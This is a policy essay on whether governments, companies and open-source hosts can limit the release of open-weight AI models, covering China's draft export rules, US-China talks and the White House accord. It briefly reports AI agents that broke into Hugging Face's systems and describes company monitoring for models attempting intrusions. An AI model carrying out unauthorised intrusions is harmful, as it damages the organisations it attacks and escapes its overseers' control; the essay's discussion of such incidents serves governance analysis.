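In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) describes how this benefits Beijing. DeepSeek's first big release showed that China was closer to the frontier than foreigners, and probably many Chinese officials, had thought. Alibaba's Qwen models then put Chinese technology into companies worldwide, some of which may later buy Chinese cloud services. Start-ups that publish good models attract investors and staff. Open release also eases their chip shortage, since other companies do some of the hosting. And cheap open models undercut American companies' prices, which may appeal to a government that resents American chip controls.

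Open models suit China's domestic plans too. The Daily Jagran (2026) describes a strategy of spreading AI through manufacturing and robotics, which is easier if factories can adapt a cheap model to their own machines. Abroad, Xi has offered to help developing countries build their AI capabilities. At a New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, he proposed a shared open-source AI community and cloud platform.

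But Webster warns against treating the Shanghai speech as an unconditional endorsement. Xi went on to say that AI must be secure and controllable, and the phrase about open source comes from a 2017 plan written before large language models existed. Webster is sure that the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. It let them publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently found the risk acceptable.

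He doubts that fear of dissidents would change this, because the government already monitors online activity closely and the strongest models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason for a crackdown.

### China's draft export rules

The Chinese government may already be preparing for that possibility. Business Standard's *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models* reports that the commerce ministry met in the summer with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

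ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that met any one of three tests:

1. Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It is among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model is thought to meet the first test, since the largest took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Four meet the second, including Kimi K3. Developers could avoid the second test by making slightly smaller models, but the third is vague enough to cover almost any successful model. Reports differ on a further condition. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the limits apply to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal term for data whose leak could harm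 national security or the economy.

The ministry promised to license open-source exports automatically once they are registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Models that are already public would be exempt, so companies have a reason to publish their strongest ones before the rules become final. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministry does not seem to have issued final rules yet.

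A temporary duty to register exports began at once. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), citing an account linked to the state broadcaster, reports that within a week DeepSeek and the Chinese developer MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open release and overseas licensing. An automatic licence is hardly a barrier, but the government learns from registration what a company is about to publish, early enough that an official could act to stop a particular model.

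The draft is much stricter about technology that uses AI to generate and modify malicious code. It would ban exports of this technology, and the ministry's stated reasons include keeping it from non-state actors. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model like GLM-5.3 that can also write good exploits. If it did, China would have a tougher rule on releasing dangerous models than either the United States or the EU.

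Chinese developers have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that in November Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba announced its newest Qwen flagship without publishing the weights. The draft rules may explain some of this, but probably not all. Alibaba had also kept its best model closed in the spring, and Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* attributed this to business strategy, because Alibaba's Chinese rivals kept publishing theirs.

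### American policy and the fear of Chinese models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also favours open models. It describes them as valuable for business, research and American influence, calls on the government to support them, and leaves each developer to decide whether to publish its weights. The administration worries that if Americans don't supply open models, the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones.

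This has largely happened. Transpacifica says Chinese laboratories now provide practically all up-to-date open language models. That may be a slight overstatement, but an American ban on Chinese models would be awkward because many American companies would lose models they use every day and have no domestic substitute of the same quality.

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, calls the Chinese models dangerous. After a trip to China in November, he told CNBC that any AI-based attack came from them and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). His claim about attacks is wrong, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were built on closed OpenAI models. His proposed defence is an argument for faster American development, which does not necessarily require America to publish anything.

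American officials want more American open models and fewer people using Chinese ones. A shared limit on release would reduce the supply of both. The US government might accept this if it came to see Chinese open models mainly as a security threat, but it would have to give up trying to compete with them through open models of its own. The rivalry also gives each government an excuse not to restrict release, since it can say that a ban at home would only hand the market to the other country.

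### Countries that depend on other people's models

Most other countries are attracted to open models because they offer independence, and the United States gave them a clear reason to want it in June 2026. According to Business Standard, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Fable and Mythos, its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide. The government lifted the controls on Fable once the model had new safeguards, but Mythos is still available only to selected American organisations.

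A hospital in Nairobi that had built its records system on Fable would have lost the system overnight because of a decision in Washington. With a downloaded model, it would have been unaffected. Nobody can recall released weights. This worries arms control experts, but for a government that depends on foreign suppliers it is the main advantage of open models.

Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit* describes how diplomatic attitudes to open source have changed. Linda Griffin of Mozilla recalls that people treated it as a security risk at the first AI summit, in Britain in 2023. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the British AI minister endorsed the idea of Britain as the "home of open source AI", and the French president and the American ambassador also expressed some support. Griffin thinks only open models will give developing countries a real chance to share in AI's benefits.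 Mozilla is not neutral, since it campaigns for open source, but a poor country probably could not afford to train its own frontier model.

Open models don't give their users complete independence. Indian businesses using DeepSeek and Qwen now face uncertainty about future releases, as Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Their existing copies will keep working, but will need maintenance and gradually become less competitive. India has set aside about 104 billion rupees for chips, data, models and training, partly to depend less on others.

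These countries have little say over what Moonshot or OpenAI publishes, but a treaty would need many of them as members. Their cloud companies would have to check customers, and their courts would have to punish misuse. Their governments are unlikely to agree to this if the treaty takes away the models they can afford and leaves the best ones in American data centres. Guaranteed access to strong closed models might persuade some of them, but only if no single government could cut off that access, as one did in June.

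### The industry letter

On 24 July 2026 more than 250 companies, investors and non-profit groups published a letter against broad restrictions on open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains the full text and lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Mistral and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic.

The signatories begin with the familiar economic argument that open models are cheap to build on and let customers control their data. They add that competition between suppliers lowers prices and that customers cannot get locked into one provider.

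The signatories also argue that open models improve security. Closed models can fail or be breached in ways outsiders cannot see, and if the whole economy relies on a few of them, each is a single point of failure. Defenders need models as good as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses. Open models let many researchers look for problems, as open-source software does. The attack on Hugging Face, shortly before the letter appeared, supported their argument.

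They also admit that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they say governments should not prohibit open weights. They ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". They also want officials to distinguish ordinary distillation from the unlawful copying of closed models.

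Most of this is right, but a critic can accept nearly all of it and still want a rule on release. Few governments are considering a general ban on open weights. The more serious proposals would require testing or a delay for a handful of the strongest models, so almost everything the signatories praise could continue. Most downloads are of small models, and a farm that wants a cheap model to sort its invoices doesn't need one with advanced hacking abilities.

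The comparison with open-source software also fails on the crucial question of fixing problems after release. When somebody finds a flaw in a web server, its maintainers publish a repair and users install it, but if a model turns out to be good at writing exploits, attackers keep the version they have. For the same reason, waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense with a closed model, which its developer can correct, but with an open model the evidence comes too late to correct the copies already released.

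CrowdStrike, a security company and one of the signatories, has since supplied some evidence of harm. According to Ding and Anderson, it said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The hackers might have carried out the attacks with another model, so this doesn't show how many attacks open release caused.

Companies on both sides have commercial interests, but those interests don't determine which side is right. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Amazon rents out those chips, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. OpenAI signed even though it also sells closed models. The signatories' point about concentration remains strong, because a rule that only three companies could afford to satisfy would leave everyone dependent on them.

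### What governments signed in 2026

Governments produced several texts on AI during the year, and none of them is known to restrict the release of weights.

| Text or meeting | Who took part | Outcome for open models |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration, February | 88 countries and organisations | Political support at the summit, no binding duties |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July | 29 founding countries | A forum for rules and standards |
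| APEC ministers' statement, July | 21 economies, including the US and China | Support for open-source models with "strong security assurance" |
| Trump-Xi summit, September | US and China | A dialogue and an incident channel, no reported rule on release |
| APEC leaders' text, November | The same 21 economies | Praise for the group's discussions of AI |
| Trump-Xi meeting, November | US and China | A spoken understanding on military AI only |

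The New Delhi Declaration sets out broad principles of inclusive, human-centred AI. At the summit, leading companies also voluntarily committed to being more open about how people use AI and to testing their models in more languages. The United States backed the declaration, but on the last day Michael Kratsios of the White House said that the country totally rejected global governance of AI. These positions are compatible only because the declaration is not binding.

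The APEC ministers' statement is more relevant. Digital ministers from APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, met in Chengdu on 23 July. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports that China's industry minister called the statement APEC's first to secure ministerial cooperation on open-source AI. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, thinks its phrase "strong security assurance" helps governments that are wary of open models but willing to test them. Under that wording, however, one country could require an independent test before release while another accepted a developer's written promise, and both could claim to be following the statement.

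Four months later, the leaders of the same economies agreed to even less on AI. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reports that China wanted AI regulation to be one of the main themes of their meeting in Shenzhen. The final text only commends APEC's efforts to advance the discussion.

China has put more effort into a body of its own. Financial Express reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July. The organisation, based in Shanghai, is supposed to work on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. China's commerce ministry told reporters that members would get easier terms for technology exports connected with the organisation's work (IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). A country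 might therefore join to get Chinese technology, which makes the organisation an unlikely place to limit open release, though China could one day require members to adopt safety rules in return.

The United States has a rival group, Pax Silica, which deals mainly with minerals, chips and other supplies for AI. In August Washington was reportedly preparing to tell dozens of countries that they could not belong to both groups, as Kazakhstan already did. If other countries have to choose, a common rule on releasing models would require either matching rules in both groups or a separate agreement between the groups' leaders.

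### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. After the May summit in Beijing, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists saw uncertain promise in the new channels for consultation.

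The September summit in Washington had a more definite result. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and to create a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not imply a focus on machines far more capable than people. The White House said both sides would use the term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

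The two governments postponed deciding what kind of incident would justify a message and what the message should contain. The consultant Paul Triolo suggests in VOA that one trigger could be an AI agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. He thinks each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold and assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include deliberate attacks with AI, and would send the most dangerous cases, such as interference with nuclear command systems, quickly to the two leaders.

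Triolo's plan works best for closed models, whose developers have records to report from. If somebody in a third country uses GLM-5.3 to shut down a hospital in Ohio, Z.ai will probably learn of it only from the news, so a reporting system would have to include cloud companies and the victims of attacks. The channel could still be useful, because China could use it to say at once that it was not involved.

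It could also carry warnings before a release. Under the draft export rules, Chinese companies would register their strongest models before publishing them, and the ministry could pass the notice to the US government. US officials would then have a few days or weeks to warn the makers of vulnerable software. Neither government is known to have proposed this, but it would not require either to stop a release.

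On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This topic would also suit open models.

It is unclear whether the session promised for November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. But neither government seems to have announced a separate session of officials or published results from one. The leaders may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

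Trump's remarks on regulation that week were mixed. In front of the other APEC leaders, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that might "control or stifle" AI. Soon after, he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. The most charitable reading is that he rejects rules made by international bodies but is willing to make a deal with Xi. This would explain why the United States stayed out of the Finnish-Norwegian Call but agreed to a channel with Beijing. However, he also said that whoever wins in AI wins, and the American rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

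Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two governments can agree on, given their relationship. So far they have agreed only on things that don't set either of them back in the race. If they limited open release, China would lose customers and influence, and the United States would have to give up its attempt to catch up in open models.

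### Military decisions and armed groups

Bessent said that Trump and Xi also agreed at the November meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" by itself. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in their official accounts. The new understanding covers far more decisions but is much less formal.

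It is also vague, because a person who approves 200 targets in an hour counts as "involved", and neither side has explained what makes an action "major". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, agrees with the principle but says that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine. Meanwhile, the United States is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

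Bessent stressed that the understanding had nothing to do with competition. That is probably why the leaders could reach it, since each was promising to keep control of his own forces, which he wanted to do anyway.

The two presidents could not make that promise for anyone else, including armed groups, which no longer need much money to attack from the air. In 2016 and 2017 Islamic State dropped grenades on Iraqi troops in Mosul from small, shop-bought drones flown by remote control. A group that wants a drone to recognise targets by itself could turn to open image-recognition models, some of which run on a computer the size of a credit card.

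Joseph Redmon, who created a popular family of such models called YOLO, stopped doing computer vision research in 2020 because he was troubled by its military uses. His models remained available, and other people have kept improving them. The models are tiny compared with Kimi K3, so a rule on frontier models would not cover them. A large open model could help a group write the software that connects the camera to the controls, but the group could also hire a programmer to do it.

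Armed groups have duties under the laws of war, although they cannot join treaties as states do. Article 3, which is common to all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, binds each side in a civil war, including rebels. It forbids them to kill or torture people who are not fighting, or to take hostages. Customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding, also requires fighters to attack only military targets, take precautions to spare civilians, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. These rules apply whether a person or a program chooses the target, so a group that launches a drone unable to tell a soldier from a civilian is already breaking the law.

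The weaknesses are mostly practical. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol of 1977 must check that a new weapon is lawful before they use it, but armed groups have no such duty. The laws of war also apply to an armed group only if it is organised and the fighting is fairly intense, so a drug gang's drone attack is usually a matter for the police. Trials, if they happen, come late; the International Criminal Court sentenced the Congolese rebel commander Bosco Ntaganda to 30 years in prison in 2019 for crimes he committed in 2002 and 2003.

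Some armed groups will make promises of their own. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has persuaded about 50 of them to sign commitments against landmines. A similar pledge on autonomous drones might work with rebels who hope to govern one day and want foreign recognition, but it would have little effect on groups that attack civilians on purpose.

Governments have more influence over drones than over software. Chinese companies make most of the world's consumer drones, and China has restricted exports of some types since 2023. The United States and China could extend their understanding by promising not to supply autonomous weapons to armed groups and by acting against companies that do. This would not stop a group from converting a shop-bought drone, but it would make drones harder to get in large numbers.

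Governments have not yet agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a week of UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The agreement does not settle whether the accord would be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin in 2026.

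According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed any commitment to one. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text. The American position contrasted with Bessent's statement the day before, which presented human involvement in military decisions as a major achievement of Trump's trip.

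A treaty might formally bind armed groups. Members amended the convention in 2001 so that its existing rules bind every party to a civil war on the territory of a state that accepts the amendment. A new protocol on autonomous weapons could do the same, and prosecutors could then rely on it. But the protocol would govern only the use of weapons, so open image-recognition models would remain as easy to download as before.

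### Would one state always allow release?

At least one state is almost certain to release models as capable as today's, because this has already happened. It is harder to predict whether any state would allow the release of a much more dangerous model.

Rivalry makes open releases likely. A company that is behind the leaders has the most to gain from publishing its weights, because this wins users and attention that it could not win by selling a second-best service. Some company will nearly always be in that position. Its government will usually welcome foreigners adopting the country's technology, and will suspect that any proposal to stop such releases comes from a competitor.

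But rivalry can also lead governments to restrict open models. Chinese officials have talked about their best AI as an asset to protect, much as American officials do. If a Chinese company took the lead, it would have less need to give its model away, and Beijing might not want the Pentagon to have a free copy. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, judges that Beijing isn't stopping the release of open models now but is making clear that it can. A serious attack on a Chinese bank or power grid using a Chinese open model could lead Beijing to stop further releases.

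Some invented figures show how much depends on the two largest countries. Suppose that a closed model gains a dangerous new ability. Over the following year there is an 80% chance that a Chinese company publishes an equivalent, a 30% chance that an American one does, and a 20% chance that somebody elsewhere does. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one release is

1 − (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 89%.

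Now suppose that the United States and China agree to prevent such releases and each succeeds 95% of the time. The chance falls to

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 28%.

Most of the remaining risk comes from other countries, which would then need to join. In reality the chances are not independent, because a frightening incident might make every government cautious at once, or one open release might persuade other governments that nothing was left to protect.

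Premise 5 therefore describes current policy well, but it is a prediction about choices that a few governments can still change. China has the legal power to stop a release and is building a register that would give it advance notice of releases. The United States has no compulsory test and little desire to introduce one. As long as both governments would rather win users than withhold models, a dangerous open release remains the most likely outcome, and an agreement would first have to change that preference.

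## Giving companies and open-source developers a part in the framework

Governments that want to win users with open models are unlikely to soon agree to restrict them. Some people would therefore have companies, foundations and open-source developers help write the framework's rules and make commitments of their own. Even an agreement among governments would depend on them, because private bodies run most of the websites and data centres it would need.

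### Being consulted, carrying duties and voting

A private organization can be consulted about the rules, have duties under them, or vote on them. People who call for a "multistakeholder" agreement often don't specify which of these roles they mean.

The World Health Organization (WHO) consults private bodies. About 200 of them, including drug industry associations and medical charities, have official relations with it. They can attend its annual assembly and speak if the chair invites them, but only member states vote.

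Chemical companies have duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention because national laws apply it to them, but they have no vote. Companies can also accept duties directly. Under a WHO framework adopted in 2011, vaccine makers that want flu samples from the WHO's laboratory network sign a contract promising help in a pandemic, such as setting aside at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine for the WHO.

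ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, gives private groups votes. Domain companies, network operators and internet users choose most of its 16 voting directors, directly or through a committee, while governments send a representative who cannot vote. The board can reject even unanimous advice from governments with a 60% vote of its directors.

For open models, giving companies and developers duties matters more than consulting them or giving them votes. A website that removes a dangerous model helps whether or not it voted for the rule requiring removal. Consultation can improve the rules, since an engineer at Hugging Face would probably notice sooner than a diplomat that people could evade a ban by converting a file to another format. The case for votes is weaker, because a company that votes on its own restrictions has an obvious reason to keep them loose.

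### Who decides now

In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) studied how the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the UN and other intergovernmental bodies dealt with AI up to mid-2025. He finds that governments set the agenda, negotiated the texts and controlled how they were carried out, while everyone else mostly contributed at an early stage. For example, companies and civil society groups helped prepare the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but governments excluded observers from the most sensitive negotiations at the request of the United States, which did not want countries' positions made public.

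Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted a looser arrangement. A regime complex is a collection of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. Climate policy works this way, through treaties, development banks, a scientific panel and even a network of cities. The Carnegie paper gives three reasons to expect the same for AI:

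1. Different problems, such as military use and access for poor countries, need different institutions.
2. Membership can vary with the problem, and companies and civil society groups could be formal members of some bodies.
3. Governments can make progress through non-binding texts long before they could ratify a treaty.

The paper also warns that such a system leaves gaps and lets dissatisfied countries set up rival bodies.

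These readings conflict less than they seem to. Natorski studied cooperation among states, so his finding that states controlled it is not very surprising, and he leaves open whether companies could build a lasting framework of their own. The Carnegie prediction of overlapping bodies has largely come true, since the UN's scientific panel, the Paris Call, the US-China dialogue and the World AI Cooperation Organization all now exist. The warning about rivals has largely come true as well, since the World AI Cooperation Organization began without any Western members, according to CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*

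Formal membership for companies has made much less progress. The Paris Call comes closest, because companies and civil society groups signed the same text as the governments, but it gives nobody a vote. Qi Haotian, a contributor to the Brookings essays, favours "network-aware" governance, which would account for both states and the connections among private actors.

### Four speakers at the Security Council

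On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. France, which chaired the meeting, had invited them. FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table* points out that they spoke as experts and had no part in the Council's decisions.

Amodei warned that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if mismanaged, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also offered outside evaluators the kind of access to Anthropic that a food inspector has to a factory. Altman wanted common ways to measure models' abilities and classify incidents. According to Xinhua's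 *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he also proposed secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other of new weaknesses. Bengio went further, calling for licences for the most advanced systems and legal liability for their developers.

Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted the Council to share best practices and leave regulation to each country. His point about understanding is a reasonable objection to a world regulator whose staff have never tested a model, but also a good argument for accepting Amodei's offer of inspections. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, raised the opposite objection, that governments could not leave the protection of the public to technology companies (Hürriyet Daily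 News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)).

Two other countries raised points that apply directly to open weights. Pakistan said that slowing AI down must not become a new way of controlling who has access to it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo complained that developing countries had too little part in writing the standards they would have to apply. The meeting ended without an agreement.

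Delangue was the only speaker invited to argue for open-source AI. *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his argument that the greatest danger is unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies and everyone else. His evidence was the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face's systems. He also asked for a duty to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Companies like OpenAI have these records, but after an attack that used a private copy of an open-weight model, investigators would have only what the victim's computers recorded.

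Nobody had elected Delangue to represent open-source developers, and his company's interests only partly overlap with theirs. If every host had to check uploads, for instance, Hugging Face could afford the staff, while a volunteer site might have to close. FrenchWeb notes that the invited speakers did not include Mistral, the Chinese laboratories, cloud companies or civil society groups. The Council therefore did not hear from the companies that publish the strongest open models. China's ambassador spoke, but he represented his government rather than the laboratories.

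### The White House accord

Six days later, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a one-page accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) summarises its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and attempts to break into other systems.
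2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no penalties and the government cannot use it to block a model (Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*). The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only liability, regulation and an end to the race among developers would reduce the risks (NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)).

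The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and still publish a model's weights months before the audit is finished.

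Every signatory except Anthropic has published the weights of at least one model, so the accord could have included a promise about testing before release, but none of the reports mentions one. The first layer would still be useful before the weights are published, because a company that monitors a model during training may discover a dangerous ability in time to keep them private.

No Chinese company signed. The Indian Express's *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article, argues that Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that rules covering only Western developers will not reach these models. The American task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the groups the task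 force will consult, including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. Open-source developers are not on the list, though some may be consulted as companies or public interest groups.

### What hosts and foundations could promise

Hosting sites could keep provenance records of who uploaded a model, when, and which earlier model it came from. Some of the tools for this already exist, such as the model-signing software that the Open Source Security Foundation released in 2025. It lets users check that the files came from the named publisher and that nobody has altered them. A signature doesn't show that a model is safe, and criminals can also sign the models they release.

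Hosts can also remove models. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an offensive message board, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times. Hosts could share digital fingerprints of the files they remove, but these would catch only unaltered copies. Comparing the weights themselves would also catch lightly fine-tuned copies, because their weights are still very similar to the original's.

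A promise by Hugging Face alone would send some uploaders elsewhere. The obvious partner is ModelScope, which Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation started in 2022. ModelScope's *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (2026) describes the site as neutral, non-profit and China's largest open-source model community. The two sites could agree to warn each other about models built for crime without waiting for a treaty, although ModelScope would probably want its government's approval.

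Foundations have less control over models but a lot over the tools used with them. The Linux Foundation, for example, hosts PyTorch, which most researchers use to train models. Foundations could promise to fix security flaws quickly and to recommend safe file formats, because some older model files can run hidden code on the computer that opens them. They could also make licences clearer, though this would help lawyers at organisations such as hospitals much more than it would hinder hackers. The newsletter China Policy describes a voluntary Chinese standard, in force since March 2025, that sets out how open-source licences should be structured and which ones are compatible.

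The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 already gives modest duties to foundations that provide lasting support for open-source software used by businesses. The act calls them "open-source software stewards". They must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain serious flaws, but regulators cannot fine them if they don't. The act was not written with dangerous AI abilities in mind, but it shows that a law can impose duties on foundations without holding them to the same rules as a company like Google.

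### What developers and cloud companies could promise

Companies that publish weights could promise to test each model after fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as possible, and to let outsiders see the results before release. Some made similar promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), said they would publish limits on acceptable risk by the next summit. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Zhipu does not seem to have published its limits by the deadline.

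DeepSeek was not in the Seoul group, but it was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024. So company commitments are acceptable in China too. But there is no agreed test that outsiders could use to tell whether DeepSeek or Z.ai had broken a commitment.

Cloud companies could promise to know their customers. They already collect payment details, so the main question is which customers deserve a closer look. Checking only the biggest spenders would not work well. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, renting 16 chips for 18 hours to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model would cost

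16 × 18 × $3 = $864.

Renting the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $4,600 a day, an ordinary bill for a small company. A limit based on how many chips a customer uses at once would be better than one based on spending, because few hobbyists need 64. It would still miss people who run smaller models, so cloud companies would have to respond to complaints about those customers instead.

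They could also warn each other when they suspend a customer for an attack. Otherwise, a customer banned by Amazon can open an account with a competitor the same day. But a shared blacklist can ruin an innocent company, so those listed would need a quick way to appeal.

### The confidence-building measures of 2023

In diplomacy, private promises have been known as confidence-building measures. During the Cold War, these were small steps, such as giving notice of military exercises, that made each side less likely to misread the other's intentions. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sarah Shoker and colleagues, reports on a workshop that OpenAI held with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. It describes six measures and argues that companies would have to take part because they build most of the models.

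| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Use with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | The US and China have agreed on a channel but not on what should trigger a message | Good, if somebody notices the incident |
| Sharing incidents | Compulsory in the EU for the most powerful models, mostly voluntary elsewhere | Limited, because developers cannot see private use |
| Published descriptions of models and their tests | Common among large developers, but uneven in quality | Good at release, less so after modification |
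| Labels and watermarks on AI-made content | Compulsory in China, partly adopted elsewhere | Weak, because users can often remove the code that adds them |
| Joint testing and exercises | The British and American institutes test together, but no US-China tests are known | Good, because both sides can download the model |
| Shared data and tests | AISI has published its testing software, but many important tests stay private | Mixed, because developers can train on public tests |

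Companies and friendly governments have done the most on measures that did not need a rival's consent. A developer can publish a description of its model at any time, while the hotline took three years and required a summit. Shoker and colleagues did not expect such measures to replace binding rules. None of the six measures stops a developer from publishing a dangerous model, but they could help other people find out about it sooner.

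### A community that cannot sign

Many open-source projects are not legal entities, so they cannot sign a promise or a contract. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. Over the next 19 months it released several language models, ending with GPT-NeoX-20B, which was then among the largest models whose weights anyone could download. It did not become a non-profit institute until 2023.

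In 2021, EleutherAI was a group of volunteers, with nobody a government could have asked to sign an agreement. But the volunteers could not afford the chips they needed, and Google and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied them for free. Either company could have promised to provide chips only for models that would go through a safety test before release. In practice, the volunteers would then have had to have their models tested, even though they had not signed a treaty.

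Hosts can do something similar through their terms of use. Anyone who opens an account accepts the terms with a click, even under a false name, and the site can close the account of a project that breaks them. A foundation can also act on behalf of a project it supports. The Internet Engineering Task Force, for example, writes many of the internet's technical standards but has no formal membership and decides by "rough consensus" instead of votes. For most of its history, a non-profit called the Internet Society handled its legal affairs.

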